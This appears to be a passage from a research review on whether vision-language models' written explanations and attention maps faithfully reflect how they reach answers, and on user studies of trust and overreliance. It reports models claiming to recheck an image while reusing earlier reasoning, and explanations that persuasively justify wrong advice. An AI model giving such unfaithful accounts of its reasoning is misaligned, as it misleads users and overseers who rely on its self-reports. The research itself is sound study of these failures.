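The viewer has only the text and the map, and so cannot tell an entirely faithful explanation from an entirely unfaithful one. A conflict between the text and the map is a useful warning, but it does not show which is wrong, and possibly neither is. If the answer depended on both the sausage and the tray, the text could name one and the map could highlight the other.

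Agreement between the text and the map is more informative when it involves something odd. People rarely give a paper tray as a reason for calling a meal unhealthy, so if the text mentions the tray and the map highlights it, training on human reasons is unlikely to explain the agreement.

How strongly agreement supports the text's explanation also depends on how the map was made. Suppose the text cites the sausage, and a separately computed map would highlight the sausage in 90% of the cases where the sausage produced the answer and in 30% of the cases where the tray did. Seeing the sausage highlighted then triples the odds that the sausage, rather than the tray, produced the answer. But if software makes the map by finding whatever the text mentions, it will highlight the sausage in both cases, and the odds won't change. To find out which object produced the answer, someone has to change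 the sausage and the tray in turn, as deletion and counterfactual tests do.

### Right region, wrong description

Spot-the-difference puzzles give models little chance to guess from general knowledge. For *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs in which one to five objects had changed colour, moved or disappeared. They tested 12 models and examined attention maps for some of the failures.

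In one pair of pictures, two pieces of furniture had swapped places. The attention was diffuse, and the model called the pictures the same. In another pair, the attention map highlighted the food that differed, but the text described the food as identical. Lv and colleagues take this as proof that the model registered the difference and then ignored it.

That goes too far, because the model may have used the food without recognising the difference, as PaliGemma may have done with the dog's collar. If so, its text may have matched what it computed. The paper gives examples of both kinds of failure but does not estimate how common either is.

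Its scores do show that models can detect changes without describing them correctly. For pairs with several differences, the researchers asked each model how many there were, then gave it that number and asked it to find them. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for the accuracy of its counts but only 58.3% for the accuracy of its descriptions. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3%.

Lv and colleagues call the lower figure "reasoning faithfulness", but it measures whether the explanations are correct, because the judge compared the descriptions with the actual edits. Also, a model that has counted too many differences can comply with the follow-up question only by making one up.

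### How much the answer and the explanation draw on the image

An explanation can describe a photograph in detail even if the answer came mostly from the wording of the question. To check for this, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) measures how much the image and the text contributed to each output. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the image patches and pieces of text, and the winnings are the probability of the model's output.

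Suppose there are only two players, the whole image and the whole question. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.2 with neither, 0.6 with the question alone, 0.3 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the question first raises the probability by 0.4, and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, an average of 0.2. The image's share is therefore 0.2 out of 0.7, or 29%.

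With $p$ pieces, the value of piece $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is any set of pieces without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output's probability when the model receives only the pieces in $S$. The fraction gives every order of adding the pieces equal weight. Thirty pieces already have about a billion possible sets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimated the values from a small random sample. They ignored the signs when they added up the shares, and for longer outputs they averaged over the word pieces.

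The table gives the image's share on 100 VQA questions.

| Model | Answer | Explanation written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% |

When asked where a horse was, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. Its explanation mentioned the rider, the reins, cars and traffic lights, and the image share rose to 36%. A map computed while the model wrote that explanation could fit the words well and still mislead readers about how much the answer depended on the photograph.

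The image can matter even when its share is small. The text will always count for a lot because the model needs the question in order to answer it, yet in the two-player example the image raised "no" from 0.6 to 0.9. A long description also needs the picture more than a two-word answer does. A second measure, which compares the contributions piece by piece, is better evidence. It is 1 if the answer and the explanation drew on the input in the same proportions, 0 if the contributions were unrelated and −1 if they were opposite.

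On the same questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral scored −0.07, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna 0.12, BakLLaVA 0.22 and mPLUG-Owl3 0.43. So even in the best of these models, the explanation and the answer drew on noticeably different parts of the input. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024. The newest, mPLUG-Owl3, did much better than the rest, so current models may do better still.

### "Let me check the image again"

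Reasoning models often write that they will look at the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the image affects what a model writes next. They let a model reason about an image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. The model then continued from its earlier reasoning.

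The largest model they tested, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it started from the new image, but only 34.1% after a swap. The version without reasoning training fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. Accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. Swapping the image where the model had written such a sentence unprompted made little difference to the reasoning version, which got 35.3% right.

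The model could still use the new image. When the user sent a new message asking it to look again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%, with all the earlier reasoning still in place.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention to the image. Doubling the attention weights on the image raised a smaller reasoning model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, still below the 76.0% it scored without a swap. But their measurements only partly fit this explanation. In one layer of the largest model, the attention score for the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own reminder, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The final attention scores are fairly close, but the accuracies are more than 50 percentage points apart.

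An attention map could therefore show the model drawing on the image just after it wrote that it was checking it. The words and the map would agree, but the answer would still come mostly from the earlier reasoning. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) reports that another study, *Recompute or Reuse*, also found a model reusing its written reasoning instead of reading the current image.

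Pictures do not normally change halfway through a conversation, so relying on earlier reasoning is often harmless. It becomes a problem when the model misread the picture the first time, because a second look should help then. Shi and colleagues could not run the test on closed commercial models because outsiders cannot swap an image in the middle of a response.

### Checking each phrase against the photograph

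One way to connect words with evidence is to find an image region for every phrase, as Hendricks and colleagues did for sentences about birds in *Grounding Visual Explanations*. One network draws a box for each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare across phrases, since a correctly located belly may score lower than a correctly located eye. A second network, the *phrase-critic*, therefore combines the phrases, boxes and scores into one score for the sentence.

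To train the critic, the researchers altered true sentences, for example by changing "red head" to "black head". If $S_p$ is the score of the true sentence and $S_n$ that of the altered one, the training error is

$$\max(0,\; S_n - S_p + 1)$$

The error falls to zero once the true sentence's score leads by at least 1. The system then discards candidate sentences that read badly and picks the highest-scoring one that remains.

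Human judges found every phrase correct in 62.0% of the chosen sentences, compared with 52.1% for the older system. The boxes can also help explain mistakes. The system described one bird's black beak as red, and the box showed a red fruit in the beak.

The locating network returns its best match for every phrase, even when the object is absent, so a box may not contain what its phrase describes. In a test on ordinary photographs, it drew a box near a man's shoulder for a blue backpack that wasn't there, and only the critic's low score revealed the error. The boxes also don't show what the bird classifier used, because the system derives the boxes from the words.

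### Explaining from the features behind the answer

Wu and Mooney instead gave the explanation network the image features after the answering network had weighted them. These features represented up to 80 outlined objects in the photograph, so an object that hardly counted towards the answer also had little weight in the explanation network's input.

They also filtered the human explanations used for training. They used Grad-CAM to compute how much each object contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are the same. In one example, the answering network relied mainly on the surfer to answer "surfing", so they kept an explanation that focused on the surfer and rejected one that focused on the waves. By the end of training, about 30% of the human explanations did not match the objects the network relied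 on for its answer. They added a training term to push the two lists closer together.

The average similarity was 0.38 with randomly chosen explanations, 0.45 with filtered ones and 0.56 with the additional term. Training directly targeted this score, so some improvement was to be expected. A separate check hid random sets of objects to estimate which ones had influenced the answer. The match between those objects and the ones linked to the explanation rose from 0.574 to 0.678 when the check considered three objects.

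On average, 1.6 nouns in each finished explanation are coloured to match objects in the photograph. Each noun takes the colour of the object that received the most attention when the network generated that word, so the link depends on more than matching labels.

The design ensures that the explanation starts from the answering network's weighted features, but not that it uses them in the same way. The explanation network applies its own attention to the objects and learns its wording from people, and a similarity of 0.56 is low enough that it could easily emphasise something else.

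### Writing from a classifier's internal state

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) went further by withholding the picture from the network that writes the explanation. The method explains a classifier that combines an image and a text into one list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and then uses that list to pick a label. A small language model receives a converted version of the hidden state and writes the explanation from it.

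A copy of the classifier's final stage then has to recover the label from the language model's output. To make the copy work like the original, the researchers use *interchange interventions*. They record a random 20% of the final stage's internal numbers for one input and paste them in while the stage processes another input. They do the same in the copy. If the swap changes the original's output from "no" to "yes", for example, training pushes the copy's output to change in the same way.

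In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on. CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white", while a version without the extra training wrote that the answer was in the sky above the clouds. CAuSE's explanation is less plausible but possibly more useful, since it suggests that the classifier relied on a shortcut. A colour version of the photograph would help test this. If the answer stayed "yes", the lack of colour was probably not the reason.

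The researchers also altered the hidden state to change the classifier's label, and tested whether the explainer's label changed too. Their combined score, which also penalises unusable output, was highest for the full method in ten of twelve comparisons, but the scores ranged from 25% to 81%, so the match was often poor.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the explainer has the same causal structure as the classifier if the copied stage matches the original exactly. Scores this far below 100% suggest that training does not produce an exact match. The proof also covers the explainer as a whole, not the sentence a user reads. The copied stage receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence, and these scores can carry information that the words in the sentence leave out.

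The language model cannot process the picture again, which rules out one source of mismatch. But the hidden state may contain details that the classifier's final stage ignores, and the language model could mention any of them. The language model also learned its wording from explanations written by people or, for offensive memes, by GPT-4o. CAuSE produces no map of its own, needs retraining for each classifier and dataset, and does not yet work for models that generate text, which include the VLMs most people use.

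## How explanations change trust and reliance

People who read an AI system's explanation usually have to decide whether to accept its answer, and they rarely have the means to run a deletion or counterfactual test first. A useful explanation would help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Some studies have measured whether explanations do this, while others have only asked people what they thought of the system.

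### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

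*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting right advice is *underreliance*.

Suppose an AI system gives a doctor yes-or-no advice on 100 X-rays and is right about 70 of them. The invented figures below compare the doctor's decisions with and without a persuasive explanation.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
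|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Right advice accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 30 | 18 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 69 |

With the explanation, the doctor reports more trust and accepts 81 pieces of advice instead of 68. These include four more correct pieces and nine more wrong ones, so the doctor makes five more mistakes overall.

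If the system is right with probability $p$, the change in the doctor's accuracy is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_r - (1-p)\,\Delta_w$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the increase in the share of right advice that the doctor accepts, and $\Delta_w$ is the increase for wrong advice. Here it is 0.7 × 5.7 − 0.3 × 30, or about −5 percentage points.

Accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. If 70% of an AI's advice were right and an explanation made people follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, because most of the advice was right. To find out whether people have become better at spotting errors, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

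Few studies measure appropriate reliance objectively. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found 22 that did, 20 of which tested novices. The studies tried various interventions, including explanations. Appropriate reliance improved in seven studies, got worse in five and showed no explicit effect in six. The guessing task that Park and colleagues used for PJ-X would not qualify as a measure of appropriate reliance, because their participants already had the correct answer.

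### Text, heatmaps and both on chest X-rays

For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Most had studied or practised in the United Kingdom or Romania. To take part, they had to complete a short quiz on three X-rays.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. Each X-ray came with some information about the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. The participant then rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The X-rays came in four blocks of 20, in random order. One block had no explanations, one had written explanations, one had heatmaps and one had both. The same classifier produced all the advice, although participants believed that each block used a different AI model. The researchers chose the cases so that the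 classifier was right 70% of the time. To encourage effort, they doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants.

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, not from attention weights. The sentences came from a text generator trained on explanations in radiologists' reports. The generator received the classifier's predicted finding along with the image features, so it justified wrong findings as well as right ones.

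Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately. When the advice was wrong, participants given only a text explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given only a heatmap.

Participants accepted the AI's suggestion more often with text alone (67.3% of the time) than in the other conditions (63.8% on average). This helped when the advice was right but its explanation was relatively poor. In those cases, accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 5.7 points higher than with text and heatmaps combined. Gains like these partly offset the losses on wrong advice, so the overall averages could obscure both.

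### Revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing explanations

Kayser and colleagues also tested whether the correctness of an explanation mattered. They used the radiologists' ratings to split the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half. Combining these halves with right and wrong advice gives four cases.

| Case | Advice | Explanation | Example from the study | Likely effect on the reader |
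|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Notices the error |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct | Aspiration | Doubts good advice |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | Bleeding in the lungs | Accepts the error |
| Convincing | Right | More correct | Pneumonia | Accepts good advice |

In the misleading case, an explanation could be correct even though the diagnosis was wrong, because the radiologists rated how well it picked out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. For example, a sentence might accurately describe a white patch in the left lung as a possible sign of bleeding when an infection had caused the patch.

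In the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice, accuracy was highest with text and a heatmap combined. It was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy with text alone was 76.5%, which implies about 84% with the combination.

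In the confusing and misleading cases, participants would generally have done better with no explanation. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with heatmaps and text together, although the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance. With text alone, correct explanations helped less and incorrect ones did less harm. Participants seem to have been less sensitive to errors in fluent text than to misplaced heatmaps.

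A doctor who does not yet know the diagnosis cannot tell a convincing explanation from a misleading one, so the four cases are more useful to developers than to users. The cases also suggest that better descriptions are not always safer. If a developer improved the text generator until it described every X-ray accurately, without changing the classifier, some revealing explanations would become misleading.

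The study does not establish why adding a heatmap to the text helped. The heatmap may have helped because it sometimes conflicted with the text, for example by highlighting one lung when the text mentioned the other. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work which found that people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and textual explanations conflicted. When both were wrong, they could doubly mislead people. Kayser and colleagues did not separate cases where the text and heatmap agreed from cases where they conflicted, so their results cannot confirm that conflict was the reason.

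### Which of the results are secure

Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons. In 20 comparisons where no real differences exist, about one will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets stricter thresholds to limit the expected share of false discoveries.

After this correction, some effects were no longer significant. The only one Kayser and colleagues name as still significant is the benefit of combining text with heatmaps when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. In the original analysis, the combination's advantage over no explanation had passed a 0.5% threshold, while the losses with text alone when the advice was wrong had passed only the 5% threshold. The main finding that text causes overreliance therefore deserves more caution than the finding that text and heatmaps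 can complement each other.

Participants' preferences did not match their performance. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85 out of 4), followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps alone (3.11). Slightly more people ranked the combination first (40.0%) than text alone (38.9%), but more also ranked it third or last. Participants estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

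Ratings of individual explanations were somewhat informative. Participants tended to find an explanation more useful when they went on to answer correctly. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, which fits the idea that an odd heatmap can expose an error. But participants rated text as the most useful throughout, including when the advice was wrong.

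Participants also took longer when they had explanations. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so adding a heatmap to text took only 0.3 seconds more. A hospital would still need to know whether the benefit lasts, because each participant used each form of explanation for only 20 cases, in an online session with no real patients.

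### Higher ratings from added text

In a newer experiment, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people seven visual explanations of AI predictions, once with and once without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The predictions covered topics including credit risk, heart attacks and demand for rental bikes. Most of the explanations were charts, and only one was a heatmap on an image of a circuit board with a suspected defect.

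After each picture, participants rated two statements on a five-point scale, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. The text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven pictures, with the largest gain for the circuit board, by 0.53 points.

Of the 128 participants, 53 failed at least one of the three attention checks, but excluding them hardly changed the results. An earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o gave similar gains of 0.43 and 0.30. The higher ratings are therefore probably real, at least for people like these, most of whom had a university degree and used AI every week.

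The meaning of the ratings is less clear, because participants did not have to answer questions about the model, find its errors or decide whether to accept its advice. A participant who misread a chart but felt completely sure of their reading would get the highest score for understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and tests of reliance for high-stakes uses.

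They also report that the rise in trust was almost entirely associated with the rise in perceived understanding. But the same person gave both ratings for the same picture, so a generally favourable impression could have raised the two together. The experiment varied the text, not people's understanding, so it cannot establish that understanding caused the trust.

The text for the circuit board also mentioned an earlier study in which such heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include improvements like this where available. A reader could have trusted the prediction more because of this figure alone, without working out what the highlighted area meant.

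Asking one model to describe another model's explanation can also mislead readers. GPT-5.6 Sol received the picture and some background on the task, but did not examine the system that made the prediction. If the heatmap was unfaithful to that system, an accurate description of the heatmap would repeat the error in clear, confident prose.

### Agreement as a persuasive cue

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high, sometimes with bad advice. None of the participants were professional car dealers. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

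GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from specifications such as mileage and age, and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. Half of those who saw the separate assessments and half of those who didn't also got written explanations, which made four groups of 60. Each participant judged 16 cars.

The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the separate assessments agreed and when they conflicted. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether the advice was right.

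| Information shown | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The group with the most information made the most correct decisions, but it was also the worst at rejecting wrong advice. Compared with the group that saw only the overall advice, it followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Because the advice was right three times out of four, its accuracy was about 5 points higher (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4). All four groups would have been more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted every piece of advice.

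Mishra and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for the share of correct decisions. The written explanations raised this share by a statistically significant amount, while the separate assessments had a smaller effect that was not significant. But neither made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

When the separate assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, even though all the assessments came from the same model, which could repeat the same mistake.

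This resembles the risk of showing a sentence and a heatmap that both identify the sausage, although Mishra and colleagues did not test heatmaps. Their design also made agreement less informative than it may be in practice. If agreement usually accompanied right answers in a real system, users could reasonably take it as a good sign. The participants had no chance to learn otherwise, because they never found out which of their decisions were right.

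Conflict between the two assessments might have had more effect if the display had explained it. The photographs and the specifications each had an accompanying text based only on that source. No text explained why the assessments differed or whether a buyer should worry about the difference.

### Predicting when a model will fail

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people anticipate a model's mistakes. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) had 180 psychology students study the predictions of a network that classified birds. They randomly assigned the students to nine groups. One group saw only the predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, made by a different method for each group, and three saw other kinds of explanation. The students then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

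Akula and Zhu define "justified positive trust" as the share of correctly classified images that a student expected the network to get right, and "justified negative trust" as the share of misclassified images that the student expected it to get wrong. Their measure of reliance is based on the sum of the two. A student who expected the network to be right every time would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who expected it to be wrong every time would score the reverse. Both sums are 100%, and a student can exceed that only by distinguishing images the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

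None of the heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations, though with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But two other methods did produce significantly higher scores. One, TCAV, reports how much a named concept mattered, such as stripes for recognising a zebra. The other shows how the image would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

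The students also rated the heatmaps least useful. On a scale from 0 to 9, they gave the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, and the other three kinds of explanation between 6.1 and 7.4. In a separate test, students compared three networks of differing reliability in cases where all three were right. Heatmaps again helped no more than having no explanation.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which supports only the conclusion that these saliency maps did not help beginners predict when a bird classifier would fail. The five methods include Grad-CAM and others that work from gradients or altered images, and none displays the attention weights of a transformer. Akula and Zhu also assumed, based on earlier work, that heatmaps are faithful for image classification, and did not test this for their network.

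### More information for breast-cancer clinicians

More detailed explanations did not help a small group of specialists either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with a system that was 81% accurate overall and gave more information with each round of ten images.

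| Information from the AI | Clinicians' accuracy | Change in trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | – |
| Adding the probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% | −0.05 |
| Adding the location of the tumour | 66.3% | +0.06 |
| Adding areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | −0.15 |

The clinicians rated their trust on a five-point scale, and none of the changes from the diagnosis-only round was significant. However, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower once the system showed the tumour's location. In the final round, the clinicians also took longer and found the system harder to understand. Every kind of AI advice still gave better results than no AI.

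All the clinicians went through the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or differences between the sets of images could also have lowered their accuracy. Rezaeian and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.85 between clinicians' trust in a suggestion and their agreement with it. The trust ratings may therefore have measured little more than whether the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's own.

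A second paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), apparently analyses the same experiment, since the procedure, number of participants and average age are identical, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that stress ratings rose by 0.39 points when the system began to show tumour locations, while mental demand did not change significantly.

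The paper is mainly about the effect of the probabilities. When the AI gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than in the round without probabilities. This looks like sensible caution. According to the abstract, high confidence also substantially increased trust, but the measured increase was only 0.10 points and not significant.

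The claim that high confidence caused overreliance is also doubtful. It rests on a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with a reported p-value of 0.020, while the 8.7-point fall for low confidence has a p-value of 0.675. This is possible but odd, and the two p-values may have been swapped.

Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that kidney specialists and obstetricians were more confident in their diagnoses when they could inspect the evidence behind an AI's predictions. But their trust collapsed immediately when they found illogical evidence, which was a reasonable response if the evidence really was illogical.

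### Where the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies use the word "trust" differently. Truss and colleagues measured a favourable opinion, while Akula and Zhu measured how well people predicted a model's successes and failures. A well-written justification for a wrong answer could improve people's opinion but make their predictions worse, so a positive result in one study and a negative result in the other don't necessarily contradict each other.

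The results for written explanations also differ less than they first appear to. Text improved decisions in the used-car study but worsened them in the X-ray study when the advice was wrong. In the used-car study, people with explanations also rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0% without explanations), though this difference was not significant. They still made better decisions because they followed right advice more often, and the AI was right more often than they were.

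Heatmaps have produced the widest range of results. They helped the factory inspectors, made no difference to the psychology students, and compared well with text alone when the AI gave doctors wrong advice. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), however, heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses of any method tested. A box around the finding together with a written report gave the best results, but 32% of the diagnoses were still false and another 20% partly false. Each physician saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per method, so the ranking may partly reflect which X-rays came with which method.

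The differences likely depend on whether users can check what the heatmap highlights. An inspector who sees a highlight on a circuit board can compare that component with the same one on a good board. A clinician who sees the outline of a breast tumour still has to decide whether it is benign or malignant, and the location alone does not settle that. A student who sees a highlighted wing does not learn which property of the wing the network used. Mishra and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who similarly conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify an answer.

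The effect of highlighting the important parts of the input can depend on the kind of data. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), highlighting gave worse results than the control condition in a task based on tables but better results in one based on texts. Showing similar past cases was the only method that improved overall performance in either task.

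None of these user studies measured whether the explanations were faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. A heatmap can help a doctor by drawing attention to a part of the X-ray that deserves a second look, even if it reveals almost nothing about what the model's answer depended on, as was the case for the attention maps that Sadanandan and Behzadan audited.

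Wrong AI advice misleads experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Kayser and colleagues deliberately left out specialist radiologists, who might catch more of the errors in a persuasive sentence, but the mammogram results suggest that they would not catch them all.
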